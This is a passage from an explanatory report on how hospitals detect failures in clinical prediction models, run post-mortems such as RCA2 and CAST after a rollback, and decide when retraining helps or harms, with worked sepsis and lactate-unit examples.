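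Another result fits this explanation. When Kolla and colleagues refitted the algorithm without inputs that had shifted or that strongly influenced the score, including telehealth use and hospital stays, the decline was no smaller. Some of the extra false positives may have been veterans who were as ill as before but stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic.

The main known consequence was for management. Several Veterans Affairs offices track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, and that measure becomes less reliable when fewer of the veterans counted as high-risk really are.

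#### A sepsis model with more and more gaps

One of the four live systems in *Validation is not enough* is a sepsis alert used in an emergency department and on hospital wards. Its AUROC was 0.80 before release and 0.79 in the first six months of use, but its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the model's high risk estimates are too high and its low ones too low. After that, AUROC averaged 0.75 and the slope averaged 0.69.

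Over the same period, more of the model's inputs were missing when it ran, especially recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms staff had yet to complete. Missing inputs were much more closely associated with the loss of calibration than changes in patient demographics were. This doesn't prove the gaps caused the decline, because two things that both worsen over time will be correlated anyway. But the hospital could count missing inputs immediately, whereas confirmed sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days.

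### Broken feeds and new record systems

Mayo Clinic's palliative-care model has an unusually detailed public record of technical failures. Faust and colleagues list 14 errors between August 2019 and May 2023. In one, an overnight database update ran late and caused errors in the morning's scores. In another, a change to the structure of a diagnosis-code table broke one of the model's queries. Errors also followed an upgrade to the Epic record system, and an unintended code change altered the format of the model's data.

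None of the 14 was a change in the patients, and even the apparent drift in troponin tests came from the laboratory's new code. But the list is not a fair sample, because Faust and colleagues compiled it from e-mails between IT staff and data scientists, who would mostly discuss technical faults. The team also had no feed of patient outcomes, so it could not have detected concept drift directly.

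The team's twice-weekly checks should catch a dead feed within four days, but a gradual loss like that of the troponin results is harder to spot. IT staff usually fixed infrastructure faults the same day, though some repairs took up to a week during pandemic furloughs.

Mayo matches its response to the severity of the fault. If scores are a day old, clinicians see a yellow notice and can use them at their discretion. A red "do not use" notice appears only for serious errors, such as an input that has disappeared completely. This approach suits a model that informs a planned consultation, but it would work less well for sepsis, where a day-old score is nearly useless.

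Replacing a record system can reduce a model's accuracy more than a failed query does. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly became less accurate when its data came from MetaVision software instead of CareVue. The two products recorded the same measurements in slightly different ways. Changing how the model received its inputs let it work with both. The study used stored records, so no patient's care depended on the predictions.

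Running a model without showing its scores to staff can expose faulty data feeds before anyone relies on them. In *P-WIN deployment* (2026), a model for a pediatric intensive care unit ran this way for 90 days. Some of its data requests failed intermittently, and the researchers advise fixing this before clinicians see the scores.

The table compares the failures that affected tools in live use.

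| Case | How people found it | Time to detection | Likely cause | Effect on patients | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan sepsis alert | Nurses complained | 3 to 4 weeks from the first COVID-19 admission to the pause | Sicker patients, concept drift or both | Not reported | Alerts paused |
| Penn cancer prompts | Routine check | Not reported | Changes during the pandemic | Hundreds of missed prompts | Not reported |
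| Veterans' risk score | Retrospective study | Analysis began 4 years after release | Mostly fewer hospitalizations and deaths | No injuries reported; a care measure became less reliable | Researchers urged regular monitoring |
| Sepsis model with missing inputs | Retrospective study | Visible within 6 months in hindsight | Possibly late and missing data | Not measured | Model left unchanged during the study |
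| Mayo troponin feed | Staff checked input charts | Not reported | New laboratory code | Not reported | New code linked to the old feature |
| Mayo diagnosis codes | Pipeline broke | Not reported | Restructured table | Not reported | Repair needed; details not reported |

The evidence in this record is weakest on how patients were affected. Only the Penn case includes an estimate of how many people missed something they should have received, and none of the accounts describes a retrospective review of individual patient charts.

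### No published case of an automatic rollback

We found no published account of an automatic rollback of a clinical model. Such rollbacks may have happened anyway, since hospitals have little reason to publicize a safeguard that worked and, until recently, had few places to report AI failures. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reported in August 2026 that the patient-safety organization ECRI had opened its network to reports of AI errors.

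Automatic rollback may also be rare because the monitoring it depends on is rare. Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) monitored their models with ad hoc methods. One senior informatics doctor recalled that the first goal was to check each model once a year. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more advanced framework, in active use at Stanford Health Care, that ties monitoring to specific actions when a system fails. It is meant to support governance decisions about which systems to update, modify or decommission, so it is not an example of software acting alone.

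Pathology guidance comes closer to automatic rollback. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends stop thresholds that can lead to temporary suspension, and a rollback plan for every update, but it doesn't report whether any laboratory has done this. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) presents COVID-19 models designed to monitor and update themselves. Developing and validating such a model is still far from letting it replace itself in patient care, and an update installs a new version rather than restoring an old one.

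Claims that automatic rollback protects patients therefore rest on evidence from ordinary software, tests on stored data such as AEGIS, and cases where people made the decision. No one has published a rate of false rollbacks in hospitals or measured how staff cope when an alert changes without warning. A vendor that claims experience with automatic rollback in hospitals should be able to produce the logs, including what triggered each rollback and what happened to patients afterward.

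We can use the figures from the 24 hospitals to make a rough guess at what a trigger would have done in Michigan. The guess relies on a control chart with limits at three standard deviations, using the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case as the reference period.

The upper limit for the share of patients with an alert is 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the second week of the outbreak, so the software would have withdrawn the model. But the number of alerts that week was slightly below the earlier average, so the share had risen mainly because healthier patients had gone home.

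The limit for alerts per day is about 1,047. The third week was just below it, at 1,042, and the fourth week was far above it. A trigger set at that limit would have fired at about the same time as Michigan paused the alerts, so it would have been little better than listening to the nurses. A single hospital's figures vary more than the total for 24 hospitals, so its limits would be wider and its trigger probably slower.

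A rollback triggered by low sensitivity might never have happened, because extra alerts tend to catch more cases. Choosing a fallback would also have been difficult. Any version trained before the pandemic would have had no COVID-19 fevers in its training data, and even the bedside qSOFA rule counts fast breathing, which COVID-19 also causes.

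## How should a post-mortem be run so that it finds the causes?

A post-mortem should establish the causes and record what most published hospital accounts leave out, such as which patients were harmed and what the hospital changed afterwards. Software companies and hospitals each have their own way of writing post-mortems, and a post-mortem of an AI rollback needs parts of both.

### Blameless post-mortems and RCA2

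Many software teams follow Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the handbook of the engineers who keep the company's services running. At Google, release rollbacks and monitoring failures commonly lead to a post-mortem. Teams agree on the criteria for a post-mortem before anything goes wrong, and anyone with a stake in the service can request one for an event that doesn't meet them.

People who expect punishment hide their mistakes, so a "blameless" post-mortem assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Its writers therefore ask why an engineer had incomplete or wrong information rather than why the engineer was careless.

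Google's later workbook also has a chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, which works through a real outage. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers when the process failed halfway, after erasing the disks. When they ran it again, the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased every machine of that type worldwide. Few users noticed because there was spare capacity elsewhere, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

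Google's example of a bad post-mortem for this outage names culprits and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The good version examines how one operation could reach so many machines, and proposes limits on that. A similar incident three years later did much less damage, which Google credits to the changes made after the first one.

Hospitals usually use root-cause analysis. The US National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), short for "root cause analysis and action", was written to improve it. A team of four to six people starts within 72 hours and finishes within 30 to 45 days. The team includes an expert on the process and someone who knows nothing about it, and the foundation suggests adding a patient representative with no connection to the event. The team can't discipline anyone. Another part of the organization handles crimes and deliberately unsafe acts.

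The two methods differ on who should write the report. Google wants everyone who took part in the incident to contribute, because a team working alone can overlook causes. The foundation interviews those people but keeps them off the team, since they may feel guilty and demand excessive remedies, or steer the others away from their own part in the event. A hospital can combine the two by having the engineers who handled the rollback write the timeline and other people judge the causes.

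RCA2 also helps a hospital decide which rollbacks deserve a full review. One person scores each event by how often it is likely to happen and, as with the first-day severity grade, by the worst outcome that could plausibly have followed. In the sample scoring table, any event that could plausibly have killed a patient, such as three weeks of missed sepsis alerts, gets the top score, however rare it is.

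The weekly rule described earlier would roll back a working model by chance once or twice a year, and a six-week inquiry into each case would waste time. The foundation lets hospitals review similar near misses together every three or six months. False rollbacks could be reviewed the same way once a replay has shown that the model was working.

### Strong and weak actions

The foundation considers choosing corrective actions the most important step. It ranks the actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing.

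| Strength | Examples from RCA2 | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that fit only the correct connector; fewer steps in a process | Code that rejects a lactate result without a known unit |
| Intermediate | Checklists; alerts about drug interactions; two nurses calculating a dose independently | A daily automatic comparison of lactate values with last month's |
| Weaker | Training; warnings; new policies; one person checking another's calculation | An e-mail asking the laboratory to announce changes |

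Every review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. Each action needs one responsible person, not a committee, as well as a completion date and a way to measure whether it worked. A senior manager, preferably the chief executive, approves or rejects each one and records the reason for any rejection.

The ranking was designed for hospital wards, and it lists software changes as intermediate. That seems too low for code that makes an error impossible, as a tube that fits only one connector does, and too high for a pop-up message that staff can close without reading.

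### What hospital investigations produce

Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, read 300 Australian reports on incidents in the most serious category of harm. They rated 6% of the recommendations strong, 51% medium and 43% weak. Forty-two reports had no recommendations and another 30 had only weak ones, so 24% of the investigations would fail RCA2's minimum.

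Nearly half of the contributing factors (47%) concerned people, for example how staff communicated or made decisions, and 32 reports listed no other kind. The median report had two contributing factors, whereas human-factors experts who analyzed aviation incidents found 15 or 16. Yet almost all the Australian investigators said they had taken a systems approach, so using the term is evidently not enough.

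The same pattern appears outside Australia. *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, a nursing article on how hospitals respond to error, describes a study by Kellogg and colleagues in which the most common results of root-cause analyses were training and reminders about policy.

These ratings measure how likely an action is to work, not whether it did. Evidence on recurrence is poor. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and others, 2023) reviewed 11 studies of hospital recommendations, and none had comprehensive data on whether incidents happened again. In one study, similar incidents recurred despite several investigations. In another, local managers rated 277 completed actions and judged that 84% had made things better or much better and none had made them worse. This is weak evidence because managers have an interest in reporting that the actions worked.

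### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People judge the same decision more harshly when it ends badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. To test its effect on investigations, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three invented hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. The events and findings of each incident stayed the same across versions, but the patient came to little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died.

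| Response | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility, from 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Importance of investigating, from 1 to 5 | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| People who chose a punitive recommendation | 40 (19%) | 41 (19%) | 62 (29%) |

Expertise reduced the bias but did not remove it. Among the 41 patient-safety experts, 6 chose a punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm, and 10 did when the patient died. Those numbers are too small to show how large the effect is in experts. The participants also answered alone and online, whereas a hospital team might correct its members' errors or reinforce them.

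Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as predictable once you know it happened. Lea and colleagues suspect it explains why people rated every incident as highly avoidable, about 4 out of 5, whatever the outcome. They did not test for the bias.

After a rollback, reviewers will see a chart of falling lactate and may conclude that somebody should have noticed the fall. The timeline should therefore show what staff could see at the time, including the false alarms. Someone monitoring 126 features, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, will see about one false alarm at every check. Reviewers can also assess the technical causes before learning what happened to the patients. Lea and colleagues recommend testing this kind of blinding.

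### Is the search for a root cause the problem?

Critics think root cause analysis is flawed even when it is done well. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of mental health services, reports that the main objection is to the phrase "root cause", which implies a single cause at the start of a simple chain of events. Investigators of suicides rarely find such a cause.

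Barroso (2026), in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, adds that investigators choose where to stop, and tend to settle on an event that is familiar, easy to fix and politically acceptable. Barroso, a Google engineer, compares two analyses of an incident in which Google Maps imported US census data and began to show names such as "Indianapolis city (balance)".

The root-cause analysis found two causes. The evaluation tool could not detect wrong city names, and the import policy did not specify which states to check. Specialists had apparently checked four states that had no errors, while six others had misnamed cities. A random sample of four of the 50 states would miss all six 59% of the time, so the sample was far too small.

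Barroso then applied CAST, a method for examining what each team believed and why its actions made sense to it. The import team believed its policy would catch any problem, because errors in earlier datasets had been spread evenly. The engineers were slow to roll back the data because they didn't think they needed to. They didn't know how widespread the errors were, and it was unclear whether they or the import team were responsible. Neither of the two root causes explains that delay. According to an article published by USENIX, Google has adopted CAST, which comes from Nancy Leveson's work at MIT.

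This is one incident, presented by an advocate of the newer method, and a good root-cause analysis would also have covered the slow rollback. But the wider point holds for AI. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses major outages in which no component fails. If a laboratory reports a correct result in a new unit, a model can do its arithmetic correctly on the number it receives, but the alert will still be wrong.

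The National Patient Safety Foundation, which defends root-cause analysis, agrees that the term is misleading, because most incidents have several contributing factors and need more than one remedy. It blames the poor results partly on the lack of a standard method, which RCA2 is meant to provide. This explanation is plausible but largely untested. In the Australian sample, 39% of the investigations used root-cause analysis or RCA2, but Bowditch and colleagues did not compare the results of different methods. Until somebody does, the safest course is to keep RCA2's deadlines, owners and measures, and to add CAST's questions about beliefs and responsibilities.

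England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework addresses the earlier decision of how much effort to spend on each incident. Lea and colleagues cite it as part of a move towards proportionate responses and away from subjective thresholds of harm. Under this approach, a rollback that injured nobody could get a full investigation if there was a lot to learn from it, while a well-understood fault might need only a short review. Lea and colleagues doubt that a new policy is enough, because people in their experiment still thought an investigation mattered more when the patient had died.

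### A short report on an invented rollback

Suppose a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a week, and each week's diagnoses take another week to confirm. Software withdraws the sepsis alert if sensitivity falls below 0.65 two weeks in a row. The laboratory then changes its lactate results from mg/dL to mmol/L. A result of 36 mg/dL becomes 4.0 mmol/L, so the model receives numbers about one-ninth as large as before. The report might read as follows.

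| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | For 22 days, the alert used lactate values nine times too low. It missed 13 patients whom it should have caught. |
| Timeline | Day 1, 07:00: the laboratory changes the unit. Day 15: the alert has caught 12 of week 1's 20 cases. Day 22, 09:00: it has caught 11 of week 2's 20, and software restores the earlier version. Day 23, 11:00: the model owner sees that lactate is still wrong and switches to qSOFA, the bedside rule. |
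| Why detection took three weeks | The only trigger depended on confirmed diagnoses. Nobody compared incoming lactate values with the previous month's, which would have revealed the change on day 1. |
| Trigger | It worked as designed. |
| Fallback | It failed for 26 hours because the earlier version used the same lactate feed. It had passed its check because the stored test patients had lactate values in the old unit. |
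| Contributing conditions | The code ignored units. The vendor had tested it with only one. The laboratory told doctors about the change but had no list of the software that used its results. |
| Harm | There were 63 sepsis cases. The alert caught 37, and a replay with converted values caught 50. Of the 13 others that the replay caught, 8 patients had antibiotics before the alert was due. The other 5 started one to six hours late, and one of them needed intensive care. |
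| Still unknown | Whether the wrong values affected two other tools that use lactate. |

The report should also give the evidence on each suspected cause, including those the team ruled out. Otherwise, the next investigator may have to repeat the work.

| Suspected cause | Evidence for | Evidence against | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients were less ill | Median lactate fell from 14.4 to 1.6 | It fell within an hour, and blood pressure and heart rate did not change | Ruled out |
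| The latest model release had a bug | The vendor had released it five days earlier | The previous version gave the same scores on the same inputs | Ruled out |
| The analyzer read too low | All the low values came from one laboratory | A control sample of 36 mg/dL read 4.0 mmol/L, which is correct | Ruled out |
| The unit changed | The unit in the raw messages changed at 07:00 on day 1, and converting the values raised sensitivity from 59% to 79% | None found | Confirmed |

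The laboratory's change made the alert fail for three weeks only because the code also ignored units and nobody was monitoring the inputs. If the team names the laboratory's change as the root cause, the obvious remedy is to tell the laboratory to be more careful, which is a weak action. The team can instead choose the condition that the hospital can remove most reliably, regardless of which came first.

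| Action | Strength | Owner | Due | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert known lactate units and reject all others | Stronger | Vendor's lead engineer | 2 weeks | 100 test messages with wrong, missing or misspelled units produce no wrong values |
| Compare each input's median with last month's every day | Intermediate | Model owner | 4 weeks | A planted ninefold change raises an alarm within 24 hours |
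| Replace the stored test patients with recent ones every week | Intermediate | Hospital data analyst | 4 weeks | The fallback fails its check when the analyst plants a wrong unit |
| Require the laboratory to notify the model owner before changing a unit | Weaker | Laboratory manager | 1 week | The model owner has notice of each of the next ten changes |

The vendor's action should have the highest priority because it would have prevented the failure. The laboratory's notice is still useful for the two weeks before the new code arrives.

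### When the vendor holds the code and the hospital holds the data

In this example, the vendor could blame the laboratory for changing the unit, and the hospital could blame the vendor for ignoring it. Each could support its claim with records that the other can't see. Barroso's case shows that unclear responsibility can delay a rollback even when the two teams involved work for the same company.

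Bowditch and colleagues recommend more independence, citing England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body and its Norwegian counterpart, which have permanent staff and are free of the pressures on a hospital's own investigators. Such bodies could not realistically investigate every rollback, so most hospitals will need their own arrangements.

One workable arrangement is for the hospital to lead, with a chair from outside both the laboratory and the team that runs the model. The vendor supplies an engineer who did not work on the release. The vendor can correct factual errors and remove trade secrets from the report, but it can't veto the findings. If the hospital and vendor disagree, the report gives both explanations with the evidence for each. In a serious case, they can also appoint an outside expert with access to the code and data to examine the disagreement.

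Even without seeing the code, the hospital can learn a lot by running the replay test on a copy of the model that the vendor hosts. In the invented case, it could submit the same 20 patients' data twice, once with lactate in mg/dL and once in mmol/L, with the unit correctly labelled each time. If the scores differ by more than rounding would explain, the software is mishandling the unit.

This kind of test can't show whether the same mistake affects other inputs, such as glucose or creatinine, unless the hospital tries each one. An engineer with access to the code could search for the mistake in minutes. The contract should therefore require the vendor to run a test copy, answer written questions by a deadline, and search for related faults.

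### AI tools that look for causes

AI tools can already do part of this work. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes several that Google's engineers use. One suggests a likely cause during an incident, and in a controlled comparison it cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%. Another builds a page of relevant charts for each incident. Google reports a reduction of about 44% for the incidents this second tool supports.

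Neither figure measures how often a diagnosis is wrong. A tool can save time even if its diagnosis is wrong, because engineers often end an outage by reversing a recent change without knowing why it failed. Automated detection of unusual patterns also increased the number of findings by 195%, but Google does not report how many of the extra ones were relevant.

Every night, Google tests its AI agents on recent incidents and compares their answers with ones that engineers have verified. An answer counts as correct only if it gives the exact remedy, such as the particular program and version to roll back. Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish no scores from these tests, though they show one case in which an agent misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem. Anthropic's test of its automated code reviewer, described earlier, covered only one known bug.

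A hospital could run its own test of a tool on past incidents with known causes, but it would need many of them. If the tool named the right cause in 16 out of 20, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The test should also include incidents that nobody could explain, to check whether the tool reports that the evidence is insufficient or gives an unsupported cause.

Automated tools are safer for drafting a post-mortem than for finding causes, because a person can check each line of a timeline against the original log, while a claim about causes is harder to check. Google's tools can assemble a timeline from chat messages, notes and commands, write the post-mortem into a shared document, file the actions and assign them to engineers. However, an engineer who never agreed to an action may not carry it out.

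Google also keeps the AI that writes code separate from the AI that tests it, so that they don't share the same blind spots. For the same reason, a hospital shouldn't rely on a vendor's AI tool alone to investigate that vendor's model. The team should list its own suspected causes before reading the tool's answer, because a confident explanation can stop people from looking for others.

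## When does retraining help, and when does it do harm?

Once an investigation has found the cause, the hospital can choose a remedy. Retraining is the best-known one, but it is suitable for only some causes and can worsen problems that have other causes.

| Cause | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A feed sends wrong values | Repair the feed and recalculate stored features | What the model learned is still true, and only its inputs are wrong |
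| A release introduced a bug | Reverse the code | The earlier code has a known record |
| All scores have moved up or down, but the ranking holds | Move the threshold | The sickest patients still have the highest scores |
| The ranking holds, but staff read the scores as risks and the risks are wrong | Recalibrate | Only two numbers change, so a few dozen new cases may be enough |
| The same inputs predict different outcomes, or a new kind of patient has become common | Retrain | The old data did not contain the relation that the model now needs |
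| The training goal or an input favors the wrong behavior | Redesign | New data would lead to the same mistake |
| A simple rule does as well, or new treatment has made the prediction pointless | Retire the model | Every alert takes staff time |

Repairs to feeds and code come first, because retraining or moving a threshold while the inputs are wrong fits the model to the fault.

### Remedies smaller than retraining

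Recalibration usually means fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*, to recent patients:

log-odds of the new risk = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the old risk

Recalibration changes the log-odds of a predicted risk *p*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by multiplying it by *b* and adding *a*. If *a* is −0.7 and *b* is 1, a predicted risk of 20% becomes 11%. As long as *b* is positive, the ranking stays the same, so recalibration can't help a model that has begun to rank patients badly. If staff see only an alert and never the risk itself, moving the alert threshold has the same effect and is simpler.

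Some miscalibrated models can be left alone. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year, even during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but net benefit did not change significantly. Net benefit is calculated by counting true alerts and subtracting false ones, which are weighted according to the alert threshold. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one true alert.

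The result is reassuring but not conclusive. Most of the researchers worked for the company Dedalus HealthCare and were testing models they had built. They also took sepsis and delirium diagnoses from discharge codes, which don't record when the illness began, so an alert that came too late could still count as correct.

Teams can't easily know in advance which remedy will be enough. *Some models are useful, but when?* (2024) likens choosing whether to refit, recalibrate or keep a model to making an investment, because a team knows only how well recalibration worked last time. When concept drift is rapid, recalibration does worse than a full refit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found more support for small changes. When a shift had made a model worse, resetting the threshold every period kept the system to its promised reliability more often than any retraining policy did, but it also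 sent more cases to people for review.

Retraining may also be impossible when a hospital needs it most. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that after an abrupt change in practice, such as a drug safety warning, there are no earlier data to retrain on. Michigan faced this problem with COVID-19 in April 2020. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a week needs about six months to collect 500. Until then, it has to use a rule that people can edit by hand or go without an alert.

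### Retraining on a faulty feed

Suppose a laboratory switches its lactate results from mg/dL to mmol/L, as in the invented post-mortem, but this time nobody notices. The team sees only that the model's sensitivity has fallen, and retrains it on the latest data.

For example, a model with one input might calculate the log-odds of sepsis as −5 + 0.1 × lactate. The faulty lactate values are one-ninth of the correct ones, so retraining on them raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the predicted risk for two patients.

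| Model and feed | Normal lactate (9 mg/dL) | High lactate (36 mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, correct feed | 1.6% | 20% |
| Original model, faulty feed | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Retrained model, faulty feed | 1.6% | 20% |
| Retrained model, repaired feed | 96% | Over 99.9% |

In the third row, the problem seems to be solved. Ordinary validation would confirm this, because the test patients' results come from the same feed as the training data. When somebody finds the unit error months later and repairs the feed, the alert goes off for nearly everyone.

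The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it can suppress alerts. If the original model expects mmol/L and the feed switches to mg/dL, retraining cuts the weight from 0.9 to 0.1. Once the feed is repaired, the two patients have predicted risks of 0.7% and 1.0%, and neither gets an alert. A real model has many inputs, so the errors would usually be smaller and harder to notice.

Faults that affect only some records do subtler damage. In the earlier streaming example, 60% of customers who appeared inactive normally left, but a failed join lowered that figure to 43%. A model retrained that month would learn the lower figure and, once the join worked again, underestimate how likely inactive customers are to leave.

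The safe order is to repair the feed, correct the stored values, and then measure the original model again. It will often need no further change. If some values can't be corrected, the team should permanently mark their dates, or next year's scheduled retraining will include the faulty values. If a model trained on faulty data is already in use, the team has to replace it and repair the feed at the same time.

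Even if the laboratory keeps the new unit permanently, converting the values is better than retraining, because the conversion is exact and the hospital can still use years of older data. Retraining makes more sense when no conversion exists, for example because a new test measures a slightly different substance.

### Feedback from the model's own alerts

Retraining on correct data can also do harm. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of vital signs would go into septic shock without early treatment. The model's alert flags them, treatment prevents half the cases, and the records show a rate of 20%. A model retrained on those records estimates a 20% risk for the next patients with that pattern. If the alert threshold is 30%, those patients get no alert, early treatment becomes less likely, and the true rate rises back towards 40%.

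Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, also describe a loop that makes a prediction come true. In their hypothetical case, a model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients therefore go without it and die, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%.

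#### The simulation by Vaid and colleagues

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a preprint of a paper published in 2023. They used the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. For the retraining test, they divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. They simulated its use in the next period by changing a set share of correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if the alerts had saved those patients. They then retrained the model on the altered records, reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

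When 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, a single retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so the number of survivors with a false alarm rose from 56 to 73 out of every 100.

These figures probably overstate the harm from successful treatment, because the simulation also included neglect of patients with low scores, which it represented by changing 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths. If 70 of every 1,000 patients die, the 5% setting removes about three deaths from the records, while neglect adds about four. The added deaths are more damaging because those patients look healthy, and the threshold must still catch 90% of all deaths.

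The averages across all retrainings fit this explanation. Specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when the share of deaths prevented rose from zero to 5%, but only to 0.41 when it rose to 50%. Vaid and colleagues conclude that retraining harms models even with little or no neglect. They may well be right, but the loss could be much smaller than the headline figures imply.

The published version gives ranges, which I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarizes.

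| Simulated situation | Loss |
|---|---|
| The hospital retrains a mortality model once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital builds a mortality model after using a kidney-injury model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The second row is easy to overlook. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so one team's successful alert can distort the training data for another team's model. Models that detect something already present, such as a brain bleed on a scan, are much less affected by this, because later treatment can't change what the scan showed.

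The researchers tried two remedies: adding an input that recorded whether staff had acted on a prediction, and dropping the patients whose predictions staff had acted on from the training data. Neither fully restored specificity in the retraining test. The researchers advise hospitals to simulate every updating plan locally and to record which predictions changed a patient's care, because both remedies require that record.

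#### A newer test on a real alert

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci et al., 2025) bases its simulation on CHARTwatch, an alert that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The team surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert had prevented harm, and a rate of 10% fitted best. At that rate, each retraining lowered AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

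This effect is far smaller than in the earlier simulation, and more believable for a typical alert. But it comes from a conference poster about one hospital, and nobody can directly observe whether a patient would have deteriorated without an alert.

The poster suggests that removing every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome may help. This also removes the false alarms. Suppose 100 patients have alerts, 20 deteriorate, and treatment saves two others. The hospital would discard 80 records to remove two misleading ones, and every remaining patient with an alert would have deteriorated. A model trained on those records would probably exaggerate the risk, so it would need recalibration on other patients.

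#### Ways to break the loop

A randomized comparison gives the cleanest data. A hospital could switch an alert on in randomly chosen wards and leave it off in the others. The control group's outcomes show how well a model predicts when nobody acts on it, as Chen, Sjoding and Wiens explain in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*. But trials are slow and expensive, and Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* that repeating one for every update is often infeasible. They propose calculating limits on an updated model's effect instead.

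Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, such as the risk of shock if doctors delay antibiotics by six hours. Such a model separates the patient's underlying risk from the benefit of treatment. It needs good records of who received which treatment and why, and its estimates can be badly wrong if doctors chose treatments based on information missing from the records.

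Some theoretical results are more favorable to repeated retraining. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that part of what a model predicts does not depend on the model, and shows that this part can stabilize retraining even when the model's own influence is much larger. This makes the model less likely to swing endlessly between too many alerts and too few, but it can settle on predictions that are still too low for patients whom treatment usually saves.

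### What studies of updating have found

Leaving a model unchanged can also do harm. In an early test, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*) trained models on intensive-care patients in Boston from 2008 to 2010 and applied them to later years. AUROC fell most for sepsis, by 0.090 in 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the old model would miss one more case than it did at first.

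Newer data helped more than training methods designed to find patterns that hold in every period, which were no more robust than ordinary training. A model trained on 2008–2016 data gained up to 0.049 over the model trained on the oldest data, but it was still up to 0.071 worse than a model trained on 2017–2019 data, which used fewer than half as many patients. The study did not separate changes in patients from changes in how data was recorded, such as the US switch to new diagnosis codes in 2015, so better data conversion might have prevented some of the loss.

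More recent methods may do better. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared suicide-risk models with models trained in the current year. After eight years, models trained on a single year's data had lost more than 17% of their AUROC, compared with 12.1% for models trained on pooled data and 7.65% for models trained with the new method.

Advice conflicts on how much history to use for retraining, and the right amount depends on the hospital. Recent records match today's patients but also contain the most outcomes that alerts have altered. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a study of feedback in which retraining on the full history was more robust than using only recent data. A hospital with a little-used alert and a fast-changing patient population should favor recent data, while one with a very effective alert has more reason to keep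 records from before the alert was introduced.

#### Updating when the data shift

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitoring software compared the model's outputs on old and new patients, so it did not have to wait for outcomes. At one hospital it detected changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests doctors ordered. (BNP helps to diagnose heart failure, and D-dimer helps to rule out blood clots.) After the BNP change, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and by 0.26 for those with nervous system diseases. The software detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

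In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, updating the model when the software detected a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best version used the previous 60 days of data. Training for longer led to overfitting and "catastrophic forgetting," in which a model loses what it learned earlier.

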